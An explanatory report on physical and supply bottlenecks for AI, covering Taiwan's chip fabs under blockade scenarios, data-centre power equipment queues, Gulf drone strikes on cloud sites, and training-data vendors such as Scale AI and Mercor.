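Even undamaged machines need attention after an earthquake, because they place patterns to within a few billionths of a metre. Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* explains that engineers clean and recalibrate any damaged machines, and often run sample wafers through the others before restarting production. Thousands of machines may need checking at once, so the speed of recovery depends on how many trained people can get to the factory. Hutcheson's *Taiwan's Earthquake* credits decades of practice for the fast recovery and estimates that TSMC's earthquake readiness has improved 56,000-fold since 1995. The precision of that number is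 doubtful, but his main evidence, that factories were running again in a day, is consistent with TSMC's account.

Chen and Lin reported that TSMC's factories never lost power in the earthquake. The company's suppliers were working normally, and planes could bring in spare parts and foreign technicians. In a blockade, TSMC would still have most of its staff but could lose its power, its suppliers, and its access to spare parts and foreign technicians.

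### Ten days of gas

Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy. Natural gas generates about 43% of its electricity and coal about 35%, according to Taipei Times (2026). Gas is more vulnerable than coal because it arrives as an extremely cold liquid, which is expensive to store. Tankers can unload it at only three terminals, all on the west coast, facing China. In early 2026, Taiwan had gas storage for 10 or 11 days. The legal minimum will rise to 14 days in 2027.

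To see how much the stocks are worth together, suppose that gas provides a fraction $g$ of electricity and the gas in storage lasts $G$ days at the normal rate, while coal provides a fraction $c$ and lasts $C$ days. The stored fuel can then supply the whole island for

$$D = gG + cC$$

days. With 11 days of gas and about seven weeks of coal, this comes to 0.43 × 11 + 0.35 × 49, or 22 days. Going from 11 to 14 days of gas adds little more than one day.

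Chao, an analyst quoted in Domino Theory, is more optimistic. He calculates that by 2027, fuel stocks and renewable power together could supply about a third of Taiwan's normal electricity use for a year, and emergency measures could cut demand by 70%. Supply would then roughly match demand. But most of that supply would come from renewables that Taiwan has not yet built, and cutting demand by 70% would almost certainly mean shutting most of its chip industry.

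The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 caused a milder version of this problem. Qatar had been supplying about 30% of Taiwan's gas. In June, CPC, the state-owned importer, hoped that Qatari shipments would start arriving again in early September (Liu, *Qatar LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026). By late September, Qatar had suspended deliveries to Asian and European buyers into November and early December (The National, *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply*, 2026).

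Taiwan maintained its energy supply by buying fuel elsewhere. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) described domestic supply in July as stable, with little effect on consumers. The government absorbed much of the cost. Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget* reports a NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion) package, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment. CPC raised the price of gas for power generators by 5.83% in September but left prices for homes and industry unchanged.

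CPC will also invest up to $4.4 billion in a gas project in Alaska and buy 6 million tonnes a year from it, according to Focus Taiwan's *CPC to invest up to US$4.4 billion in Alaska LNG project* (2026). That is enough to generate roughly 15% of Taiwan's electricity. Alaskan gas would make Taiwan less dependent on the Gulf, but it would have to arrive at the same three terminals, so it would not help much in a blockade.

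### Playing out a blockade

The think tank CSIS ran 26 war games for its 2025 study, *Lights Out? Wargaming a Chinese Blockade of Taiwan*. *Report Launch* (CSIS, 2025) describes the method. Each game paired a level of Chinese force with a level of response by Taiwan and the United States. Chinese force ranged from coast guard and militia vessels boarding merchant ships to attacks on American bases in Japan. For each of 20 weeks, the team worked out which merchant ships would sail, how many would arrive and how much electricity Taiwan could generate. In five of the games, the players chose how far to escalate.

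The CSIS team first calculated what would happen if no ships got through to Taiwan. Gas ran out after about 10 days, coal after seven weeks and oil after 20 weeks, according to a summary in The Strategist. By the ninth week, electricity production had fallen to 20% of normal, which the team considered enough only for emergency services. This is consistent with Taiwan's reliance on gas and coal for 78% of its power. With larger stocks and other preparations, Taiwan could still have had 80% of its electricity around the ninth week.

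Chip factories would probably stop well before the ninth week. Losing gas alone would cut Taiwan's power supply by more than two-fifths in the second week, unless other power plants could make up the difference. A separate study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, found that a blockade or a partial "energy quarantine" could halve power generation within weeks. According to Fox News, FDD expects that leaders would then have to choose between supplying power to hospitals and to chipmakers.

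Convoys improved the outcome in many of the CSIS games, but with heavy losses. In one game, the United States escorted ships while China attacked them offshore. Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of normal before recovering, and the United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships. In the worst game that Defense News (2025) describes, China also struck Taiwan's grid and American bases. The United States and Taiwan lost 153 merchant ships and 33 warships, and Taiwan could meet only 24% of its electricity demand. Taiwan met most of its demand in another game, in which it had hardened its grid, enough merchant ships were available and the United States fought more aggressively.

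These games are better evidence about how long Taiwan's fuel would last than about who would win, because fuel stocks and rates of use are known, while the battles depend on assumptions about weapons and about choices no government has had to make. The model also focused on energy, so it provides little evidence about how soon chip production would resume after power returned. TSMC would still need imported gases and chemicals, and foreign engineers to service its machines.

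China could also try a quarantine, a more limited measure than a blockade. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who took part in the CSIS discussion, pointed out that a blockade is an act of war, whereas China could present a quarantine as enforcement of its own law. Chinese inspectors might then delay a few gas tankers without stopping all trade. Taiwan has 10 days of gas in storage, so even a short delay would matter, and other governments would find it harder to agree on a response than to a blockade.

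### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. In its model, losing Taiwan's factories would cut the world's supply of cutting-edge logic chips by 62% and of less advanced chips by 31%. The model assumes that industries that use chips cut output roughly in proportion. In a blockade, makers of smartphones and other advanced electronics lose 60% of their output, while carmakers and makers of home electronics lose 30%. A war does more damage than a blockade because China also stops exporting chips and the fighting disrupts ports across East Asia.

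The model also includes a collapse in trade and a shock to financial markets. Its war scenario has no trade between the United States and China, and its blockade scenario has 50% tariffs.

| | GDP loss, first year of war | GDP loss, year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Some of these numbers are assumptions rather than results. Bloomberg based Taiwan's 40% loss on other modern wars. It also assumed that both scenarios last a year to simplify comparison, although it thinks a war would plausibly last a few months and a blockade would last much less than a year.

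Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's output. Losing 30% to 60% of that output would directly reduce world GDP by 1.6% to 3.2%. The rest of the blockade estimate comes from effects on other industries, trade and financial markets, which are harder to predict. Companies with large chip stockpiles would cope better than the model assumes, but a crash in AI shares could increase the total loss. CNA's *彭博:若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球 歐盟首年經損2兆美元* (2026) summarises a later Bloomberg study, which estimated that a war would reduce world GDP by more than 8%.

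The estimate for chips depends less on these choices. Bloomberg expects the world's chip stocks to run out within weeks of a complete blockade. If the factories had stood idle for lack of materials, restarting exports could take months even after ships returned. TSMC needed three days to recover from the April 2024 earthquake.

Bloomberg considers both a war and a full blockade unlikely for now. It thinks tension will most likely rise further without a major crisis, costing the world economy about 0.2% of GDP. In *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem*, Leonard (2026) reports that a Chinese military drone entered Taiwanese airspace over Pratas Island in January 2026, the first time this had happened, and that European officials saw it as part of a gradual campaign.

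### Whether the factories protect Taiwan

Many people in Taiwan call its chip industry a "silicon shield". The idea is that China would not attack factories its own economy needs, and that the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its supply of chips. The second claim has some support, because TSMC gets about 70% of its revenue from American customers. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that AI investment could tie American interests to Taiwan even more closely.

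Bloomberg's figures offer some support for the first part, since China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States in either scenario. China also relies on the strait for about a third of its imports, according to a CSIS report covered in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

But these costs do not show that chips have kept the peace. China did not invade Taiwan in the decades before TSMC existed. Swift argued more generally that when no attack happens, governments tend to credit their own deterrence strategy without studying why. Bloomberg attributes China's present caution mainly to the risk that an invasion would fail. It also thinks Chinese leaders could attack despite the costs if they believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. And American export controls already keep the most advanced AI chips from China, so it has less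 to lose.

Concentration also makes any war worse for everyone else. If $p$ is the chance of a blockade and $L$ the world's loss from one, the expected loss is $pL$. Moving factories abroad lowers $L$, but if having them in Taiwan deters a blockade, it also raises $p$. If new factories cut the loss from 5.3% of world GDP to 4%, the expected loss would fall unless the move made a blockade about a third more likely. Nobody can estimate that effect well, but it would have to be large to justify keeping the factories in one place as a deterrent.

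Taiwan has reason to see this differently, since it would bear the worst of any attack. The Stimson Center reports that American pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. If American companies could get their chips at home, Washington might have less reason to defend the island.

### How much factories abroad will help

That fear is premature because the move is slow. In July 2026, TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion, for 12 chip and packaging plants (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment was due at the second Arizona factory in late 2026 and at the third in September 2027. TSMC has since broken ground on a fifth factory there (Evertiq,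 *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus*, 2026).

Forecasts of how much advanced production TSMC will have in the United States differ widely. TechInsights' *Trump's Semiconductor Strategy* predicted that half of TSMC's leading-edge production would be there by 2029, based on the size of TSMC's investment. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expects less than 15% of its most advanced production to be there by then, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026).

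The construction schedule supports Lien's view. The second factory should open in the third quarter of 2027, less than a year after its equipment arrives. If the third takes as long, it will open in mid-2028. Three factories the size of the first would make 72,000 wafers a month, or about 7% of the world's advanced output in 2026. Later factories may be larger, but TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. The first took more than three years to build and bring into volume production, so the fifth is unlikely to contribute much before 2030.

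Factories outside the United States will help other industries more than AI. TSMC is building a €10 billion factory in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which mainly need chips for cars and industrial equipment. Bloomberg estimates that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million German vehicles at risk in 2026 and about 1 million in 2030, as production grows in Europe and the United States. AI developers will probably still depend on Taiwan for most of their processors at the end of the decade.

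## Electricity and data-centre sites

Once processors leave Taiwan, they need a building and electricity. The largest AI campuses draw a gigawatt (GW) or more, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces. In the United States, grid connections and power equipment often take longer to get than the building. A data centre can't move if its location becomes dangerous. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

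### What has to arrive

Electricity reaches a large campus over long-distance lines at hundreds of thousands of volts. Large transformers lower the voltage at a substation, and smaller ones lower it again near the building. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, divides the power among the halls and isolates faults. A power plant, on the grid or on site, must also have enough spare output to supply the campus.

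Developers can order all of this at once, so the slowest item sets the opening date. If a developer orders item $i$ at time $o_i$ and waits $\ell_i$ for it, the site can open at

$$T = \max_i\,(o_i + \ell_i)$$

The table applies recent waiting times to a developer who orders everything in December 2026. The construction time comes from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The transformer figures are averages from a Wood Mackenzie survey, cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026).

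| Item | Typical wait | Arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | More than a year | 2028 |
| The building, once it has permits | 18–24 months | Mid to late 2028 |
| Large transformer | 128 weeks | May 2029 |
| Largest transformers, for power plants | 144 weeks | September 2029 |
| Large gas turbine | About four years | Late 2030 |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | About five years | Late 2031 |
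| Grid connection for a data centre | 3–7 years, or 7–10 in some cities | 2029 to 2036 |

A developer who orders a transformer on the day construction starts will wait five to eleven months for power after the building is finished. Developers therefore order equipment before they have a customer. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it agreed to sell their electricity to Microsoft.

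Reports often confuse the queue of power plants waiting to sell electricity to the grid with the queue of data centres waiting to buy it. Bruce Bateman, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, puts the American queue at more than 2,100 GW (Manufacturing Dive, 2026), but that figure appears to count mainly power plants. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put the queue of large buyers at more than 1,000 GW in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

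Much of the electricity demand in grid-connection requests will never exist, because developers apply in several places and build in one. In Texas, requests had reached 410 GW by April 2026, almost five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of data-centre requests there to be phantom. Texas now charges at least $100,000 for a connection study and requires applicants to show that they control the site, which has slowed speculative requests.

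### Turbine blades and transformer steel

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reservations. It planned to make about 20 GW a year from mid-2026, so a new customer would wait roughly four years. Its plan to reach 24 GW a year by 2028 would shorten the wait only modestly.

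Turbine makers depend on an even smaller group of suppliers for the blades nearest the flame. The gas there is hotter than the melting point of the metal, so each blade needs internal cooling channels and a ceramic coating. Manufacturers cast the most demanding blades as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to fail at the boundaries between crystals. Few companies can cast them at the size a power plant needs. The two largest, Howmet and Precision Castparts, are American and also cast blades for jet engines, so power plants compete with airlines for their output. The ceramic coating usually contains yttrium, a metal whose export China has controlled since 2025.

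Large transformers depend on grain-oriented electrical steel. The magnetic field in a transformer's core changes direction 100 or 120 times a second, depending on the country's grid, and each reversal wastes some energy as heat. Mills reduce the waste by rolling and heating the steel until its crystals line up in one direction. The United States has one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs. Other countries also make the steel, including China, Japan and South Korea.

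Electrical steel probably does not limit the world's transformer output today. In December 2025 the German steelmaker Thyssenkrupp temporarily closed its electrical-steel mills in Germany and France because of cheap Asian imports. Gallium producers outside China had earlier closed for a similar reason. American transformer makers are more exposed to shortages, because tariffs make foreign steel expensive and the country has only one domestic supplier.

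Some bushings, which are insulated connectors that carry current through a transformer's casing, may be harder to get than the steel. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for bushings for the German company Reinhausen's tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage while it runs. These waits are longer than the average wait for a whole transformer, so manufacturers must be using bushings they ordered earlier, and delivery times could get longer when those run out.

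New transformer factories will take time to help. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Meanwhile, buyers pay deposits to hold a place in the queue, which favours large cloud companies over smaller AI developers. A US government advisory council recommended a national transformer reserve in June 2024, but nobody had acted on the recommendation by April 2026, according to webhosting.today (2026).

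### How much of 2026 has slipped

Bateman wrote in April that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2026 would slip to 2028, citing "industry analysis". The range matches an estimate by Sightline Climate (2026), a market-data company. Sightline tracked 777 announced data centres larger than 50 megawatts and found that at least 16 gigawatts (GW) of capacity was due to open worldwide in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the 2026 capacity would probably not open by the end of the year, but did not say that the delayed capacity would wait until 2028.

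Sightline's range of 30–50% late doesn't follow from its own count. If only the 5 GW under construction could open in time, 69% would be late. The range better fits its figures for 2025, when 26% of expected capacity was late and another 10% of projects moved their dates. The figures from a company called Currence that Patrizio (2026) reported in July, in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, don't independently confirm the range. They are the same count as Sightline's, identical down to the 777 projects.

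Knuhtsen and colleagues think the 5 GW figure is far too low. Their satellite images show the two largest cloud companies alone have more than that under construction. They also say the late projects are mostly announcements by inexperienced developers with no equipment on order. Their forecast of what big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved only about 1% in six months. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in dismissing rivals. A stable forecast also doesn't show that projects are on time, because SemiAnalysis had already discounted the schedules it didn't believe.

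Two other estimates suggest that delays are still common. Goldman Sachs found from records of individual sites that only 72% of American data centres due within a year had opened on time in the past, and it expected about 60% to do so over the following year. The satellite-data company SynMax estimated that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late, including some for Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied it.

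Data-centre capacity is still growing quickly. Goldman counted 8.5 GW of American additions in 2025 and forecast 13.6 GW for 2026. Its article calls the 2026 figure "scheduled", but that figure must already allow for delays, because it matches the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW Goldman expected in the rest of the year. If that 11.5 GW is 60% of what developers planned, they had planned about 19 GW. So a third or more of the announced capacity can be late even in a year when the industry builds 60% more than the year before.

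### Project Jupiter

The delay to Project Jupiter is easy to follow in public records. STACK Infrastructure is building the campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for Oracle as part of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. It was publicly scheduled to be operating by the end of 2026, powered by its own gas turbines.

Knuhtsen and colleagues traced the delay through state and federal filings. The developers applied for two air permits in November 2025, each just under the limit of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that triggers a stricter review. State officials found that the two plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, then ordered a public hearing after receiving about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbines and applied to use fuel cells from the American company Bloom Energy. The cells turn gas into electricity without burning it and would emit about 37 tons.

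But fuel cells need as much preparation on the supply side, because the site has no gas pipeline. The planned one would carry 400,000 dekatherms a day. A dekatherm holds 0.293 megawatt-hours of heat, so at an efficiency $\eta$ of 50% this supports

$$P = \frac{400{,}000 \times 0.293 \times \eta}{24} \approx 2{,}400\ \text{MW}$$

The pipeline company had contracted to open the pipeline on 15 August 2026. In March, New Mexico refused to let it cross state land, and on 15 May federal regulators opened a full review that requires the company to study other routes. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis forecasts 2029. Oracle's date is hard to reconcile with a pipeline that has no approved route.

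Equipment problems can delay data centres even when power is available. The cloud company Nebius and its developer planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site in four months during 2025. The work took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast, because cooling and electrical equipment arrived late and was slow to install.

### Ways round the queue

Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity. Projects that rely wholly or partly on on-site power make up fewer than 10% of those in the Currence report but nearly half of the capacity. Small gas engines and turbines usually arrive sooner than large ones, although they burn more gas for the same output. A site with no grid connection also needs spare units. The owner of a site that needs ten engines might buy twelve in case one breaks down while another is under repair.

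Data centres that generate their own power from gas avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they depend instead on a pipeline, an air permit and an equipment maker. Fuel cells make the permit easier to get, but Bloom is the dominant supplier, and its cells use scandium, another metal under Chinese export control.

Batteries can cover short gaps in supply but do not generate electricity. Oracle is supplying batteries to DTE, a Michigan utility, to help meet the demand from its data centre there. Chinese factories make most of the world's cells for this kind of storage.

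A data centre can also agree to use less power when the grid is short of it. Utilities build for a few hours of peak demand, so they can accept a flexible customer much sooner. Switching off for 50 hours a year reduces a site's computing time by only 0.6%. The operator can pause a training run, but people using a chatbot won't wait. Texas now requires large new customers to accept such cuts, which gives the grid operator some control over when AI systems run. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) describes developers turning to flexibility as labour shortages and local opposition add to their problems.

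Some American companies buy Chinese transformers and circuit breakers, often through brokers. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably uses equipment from the Chinese maker Sieyuan. Buying from China shortens the wait for equipment, but Beijing could interrupt the supply, as it did with Japan's tungsten.

### Data centres in the Gulf war

Building abroad is another way to avoid the American queue, and the Gulf states offered cheap energy, money and fast permits. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, drones struck data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said that drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression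 caused more damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military.

*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that customers lost access to banking, payment, ride-hailing, food-delivery and business software. No AI developer is known to have lost a training run. On 24 March, AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain after more drone attacks (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026).

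Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres far enough apart that one fire or flood should not stop every zone. If three zones each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all three failing that year would be one in a million. The failures are not independent if an enemy targets all three. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The damage in Bahrain exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services were designed to survive, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

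Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy. Software with a recent copy elsewhere can survive the loss of a region, so these customers recovered quickly. The buildings were still out of service after six months.

The war also changed plans for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which at full size could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In April, Iran's armed forces published a video threatening the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. Most of the project will now probably be spread across the country, with some of it underground and protected by air defences, according to six unnamed sources in a Reuters report (The Straits Times, 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources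 say*). G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

The first 200 MW was still due in 2026, so the war has not stopped the project. But dispersal requires more substations, backup generators and cooling plants, which are already in short supply. It also makes the campus dependent on air-defence interceptors.

### Power or chips

The tightest limit on AI has changed several times since 2023. It was advanced packaging through 2024, but by late 2025 many in the industry thought it was power. That November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in. The property firm CBRE found that North American data-centre capacity under construction had fallen almost 6% in a year, the first slowdown since 2020, and blamed power and electrical equipment among other causes (CIO Dive).

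In 2026 the evidence shifted back towards chips, rather than electricity, as the main constraint. High-bandwidth memory was sold out, and an Omdia analyst quoted by TechRadar estimated that memory costs had risen about five-fold since early 2025. The largest campuses kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio rose by more than half between late February and late May. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the richest developers can get round the queues in the table.

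A rough calculation suggests that the limits set by chip packaging and data-centre power are close. If each of Nvidia's roughly 650,000 packaging wafers for 2026 yields 15 processors, and each processor needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, they will need about 20 GW. Goldman expects 13.6 GW of new American capacity, some of it for ordinary cloud services, and other countries are building too. Small errors in either estimate would change which limit is tighter, which may be why well-informed people disagree.

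Chips probably limit the world's total compute more than power does in December 2026, because buyers are still competing for every accelerator. The availability of power determines where the chips go and which companies can use them first. If one site is late, its chips can go to another site that has power, if there is one. In China, chips are clearly the limit, since the country has plenty of electricity but makes far fewer advanced processors.

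Goldman expects American additions to jump to 36.3 GW in 2027, after allowing for delays. If that happens, sites will grow much faster than the supply of memory, and chips will remain the limit. If the turbines and transformers come late, Nadella's problem could return, first in the Mid-Atlantic, Midwest and Northwest, where Goldman sees too few new power plants and thinks some regions may have to turn data centres away.

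## Companies that supply training data

Besides chips and electricity, AI developers need data to train their models. They take much of it from the public web and buy much of the rest from specialist companies, which pay people to write, label and grade examples. Rival developers often use the same companies. In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of one of them, Scale AI, and within a week several of Meta's rivals were reportedly cutting back their work with it. In March 2026 hackers broke into another, Mercor. Both events gave AI developers reason to worry about who could see their plans, though neither caused them to run out of data.

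### What developers buy

The products fall into four broad types.

| Product | What the worker does | How the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Attaches the right label, such as "pedestrian" on part of a photograph | Predicts the label |
| Expert-written answers | Writes an ideal answer to a sample question | Imitates the answer |
| Graded outputs | Scores or ranks answers that a model wrote | Gives more answers like the high-scoring ones |
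| Practice tasks | Sets a task with a way to check the result | Tries many times and keeps what works |

The last two are used in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project through the experience of Katya, a copywriter who had lost work to AI. Several hundred people invented questions that a chatbot user might ask. They wrote an ideal answer to each, then a detailed checklist of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

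The checklists let developers train models on work that has no automatic test. A program either runs or it doesn't, so a coding model can practise without a human grader. A financial analysis has no such test, and AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write standards that can take its place. In a typical design, a second model compares an answer with each item on the checklist, and the answer earns a reward of

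$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the importance of item $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. An answer that meets items worth 5 and 2 but misses one worth 3 scores 0.7. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A developer can grade many answers with one checklist. If an expert spends five hours on the checklist at $45 an hour, and the developer grades 1,000 answers with it, the labour costs about 23 cents per answer. A rival who obtained a copy would pay nothing, and could also see which skills the developer was working on and how it judged them.

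### Why rivals share a supplier

Demand for this work comes in bursts. Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a manager later announced that the client had cancelled it. Suppose each of $n$ developers needs $\mu$ specialists on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and their needs vary independently. To cover most peaks alone, each might keep $\mu + 2\sigma$ people available. A shared supplier needs only

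$$n\mu + 2\sigma\sqrt{n}$$

for all of them. With four developers, an average of 1,000 specialists and a standard deviation of 500, separate workforces would need 8,000 people and a shared one 6,000. These numbers are illustrative, and the saving shrinks if every developer wants chemists in the same month.

The supplier also has to recruit and screen each expert only once. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

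A company that supplies training data to several AI developers doesn't gain much leverage over them as a result. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) describes financial documents showing that Mercor earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of general-purpose models. It paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin in 2025 was about 27%. If Mercor had much leverage over its customers, it would probably keep more of what they pay.

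### Scale AI after the Meta deal

Scale AI supplied Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta with training data. On 12 June 2025, Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for a 49% stake (Fortune, 2025), which valued Scale at about $29 billion. Meta got no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), so it did not formally gain control. But Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to work on its most advanced AI and kept a seat on Scale's board. By December 2026, Wang was both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer (新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026)).

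Customers reacted within days. By 16 June, Reuters had reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties and was talking to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly looking to pull back. OpenAI's chief financial officer said the company would keep working with Scale, but by 19 June Fortune had reported that OpenAI was phasing the work out.

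Catenaa's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Cut Ties With Scale AI Over Meta Deal* (2025) puts Google's spending with Scale at $200 million a year and Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million. If both figures are right, Google alone accounted for nearly a quarter of Scale's business. Google, Microsoft and xAI cut ties over the possibility that Scale would pass customers' information to Meta, though nobody has shown that it did.

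In July Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors, according to GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff in a memo that Scale had expanded its generative AI work "too quickly" (Goldman, 2025). He also wrote of winning back customers who had slowed their work with Scale, according to The American Bazaar, so the departures had evidently hurt the company.

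Droege, Scale's chief executive, said in September that the company had grown every month since the deal (Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025)). Scale doesn't publish accounts, and he had an incentive to sound confident. Some of the growth may have come from new kinds of customer, since Scale had just won a US Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million.

Scale has since moved further from its old business. Its new chief executive, Francis deSouza, came from Google Cloud. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) interprets the appointment as a turn towards corporate customers. 新浪财经 names EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Defense Department as customers, but no AI developer that competes with Meta.

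In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the companies whose models the team improves. Either Scale continued some work for them after 2025 or the list is out of date.

Competitors such as Surge AI, Handshake AI and Mercor were ready to take the work. Mercor raised money at a $10 billion valuation in October 2025, four months after the Meta deal, and earned more revenue in the first half of 2026 ($614 million) than in all of 2025. It is unclear how much of that revenue came from Scale's former customers, because demand for expert data was rising anyway. No developer that left Scale is known to have delayed a model as a result.

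### The breach at Mercor

The attack on Mercor began two suppliers away. Mercor used LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to many companies' AI models through a single interface. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that their system for building new versions ran a security scanner called Trivy without requiring a specific version that they had checked. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and because it ran in the same environment as the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, they could take those passwords.

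On 24 March 2026 they used the passwords to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Programmers download LiteLLM nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed, or about 88,000 times every 40 minutes on average, though many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions. The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers.

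Mercor was the first organisation to confirm that it was a victim, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), though thousands of companies may have been affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) states that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The notice calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, which is a better description of Trivy. For an AI developer, Mercor is a tier-one supplier, LiteLLM tier two and Trivy tier three. A developer who had carefully inspected Mercor's own security could still have missed the weakness further down the supply chain.

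Mercor has confirmed the theft of personal information, and in June it reported that the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts (Mercor, 2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) mentions a lawsuit on behalf of more than 40,000 people, which is less than 1% of five million and so compatible with Mercor's account. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that workers had filed at least seven class actions by late April. Mercor denies the allegations.

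It is much less certain whether the intruder also took AI developers' secrets. Lapsus$, a hacking group that extorts its victims, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Mercor did not answer questions about the claims, but says the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers run the work on their own platforms. No developer has publicly confirmed losing datasets or training methods.

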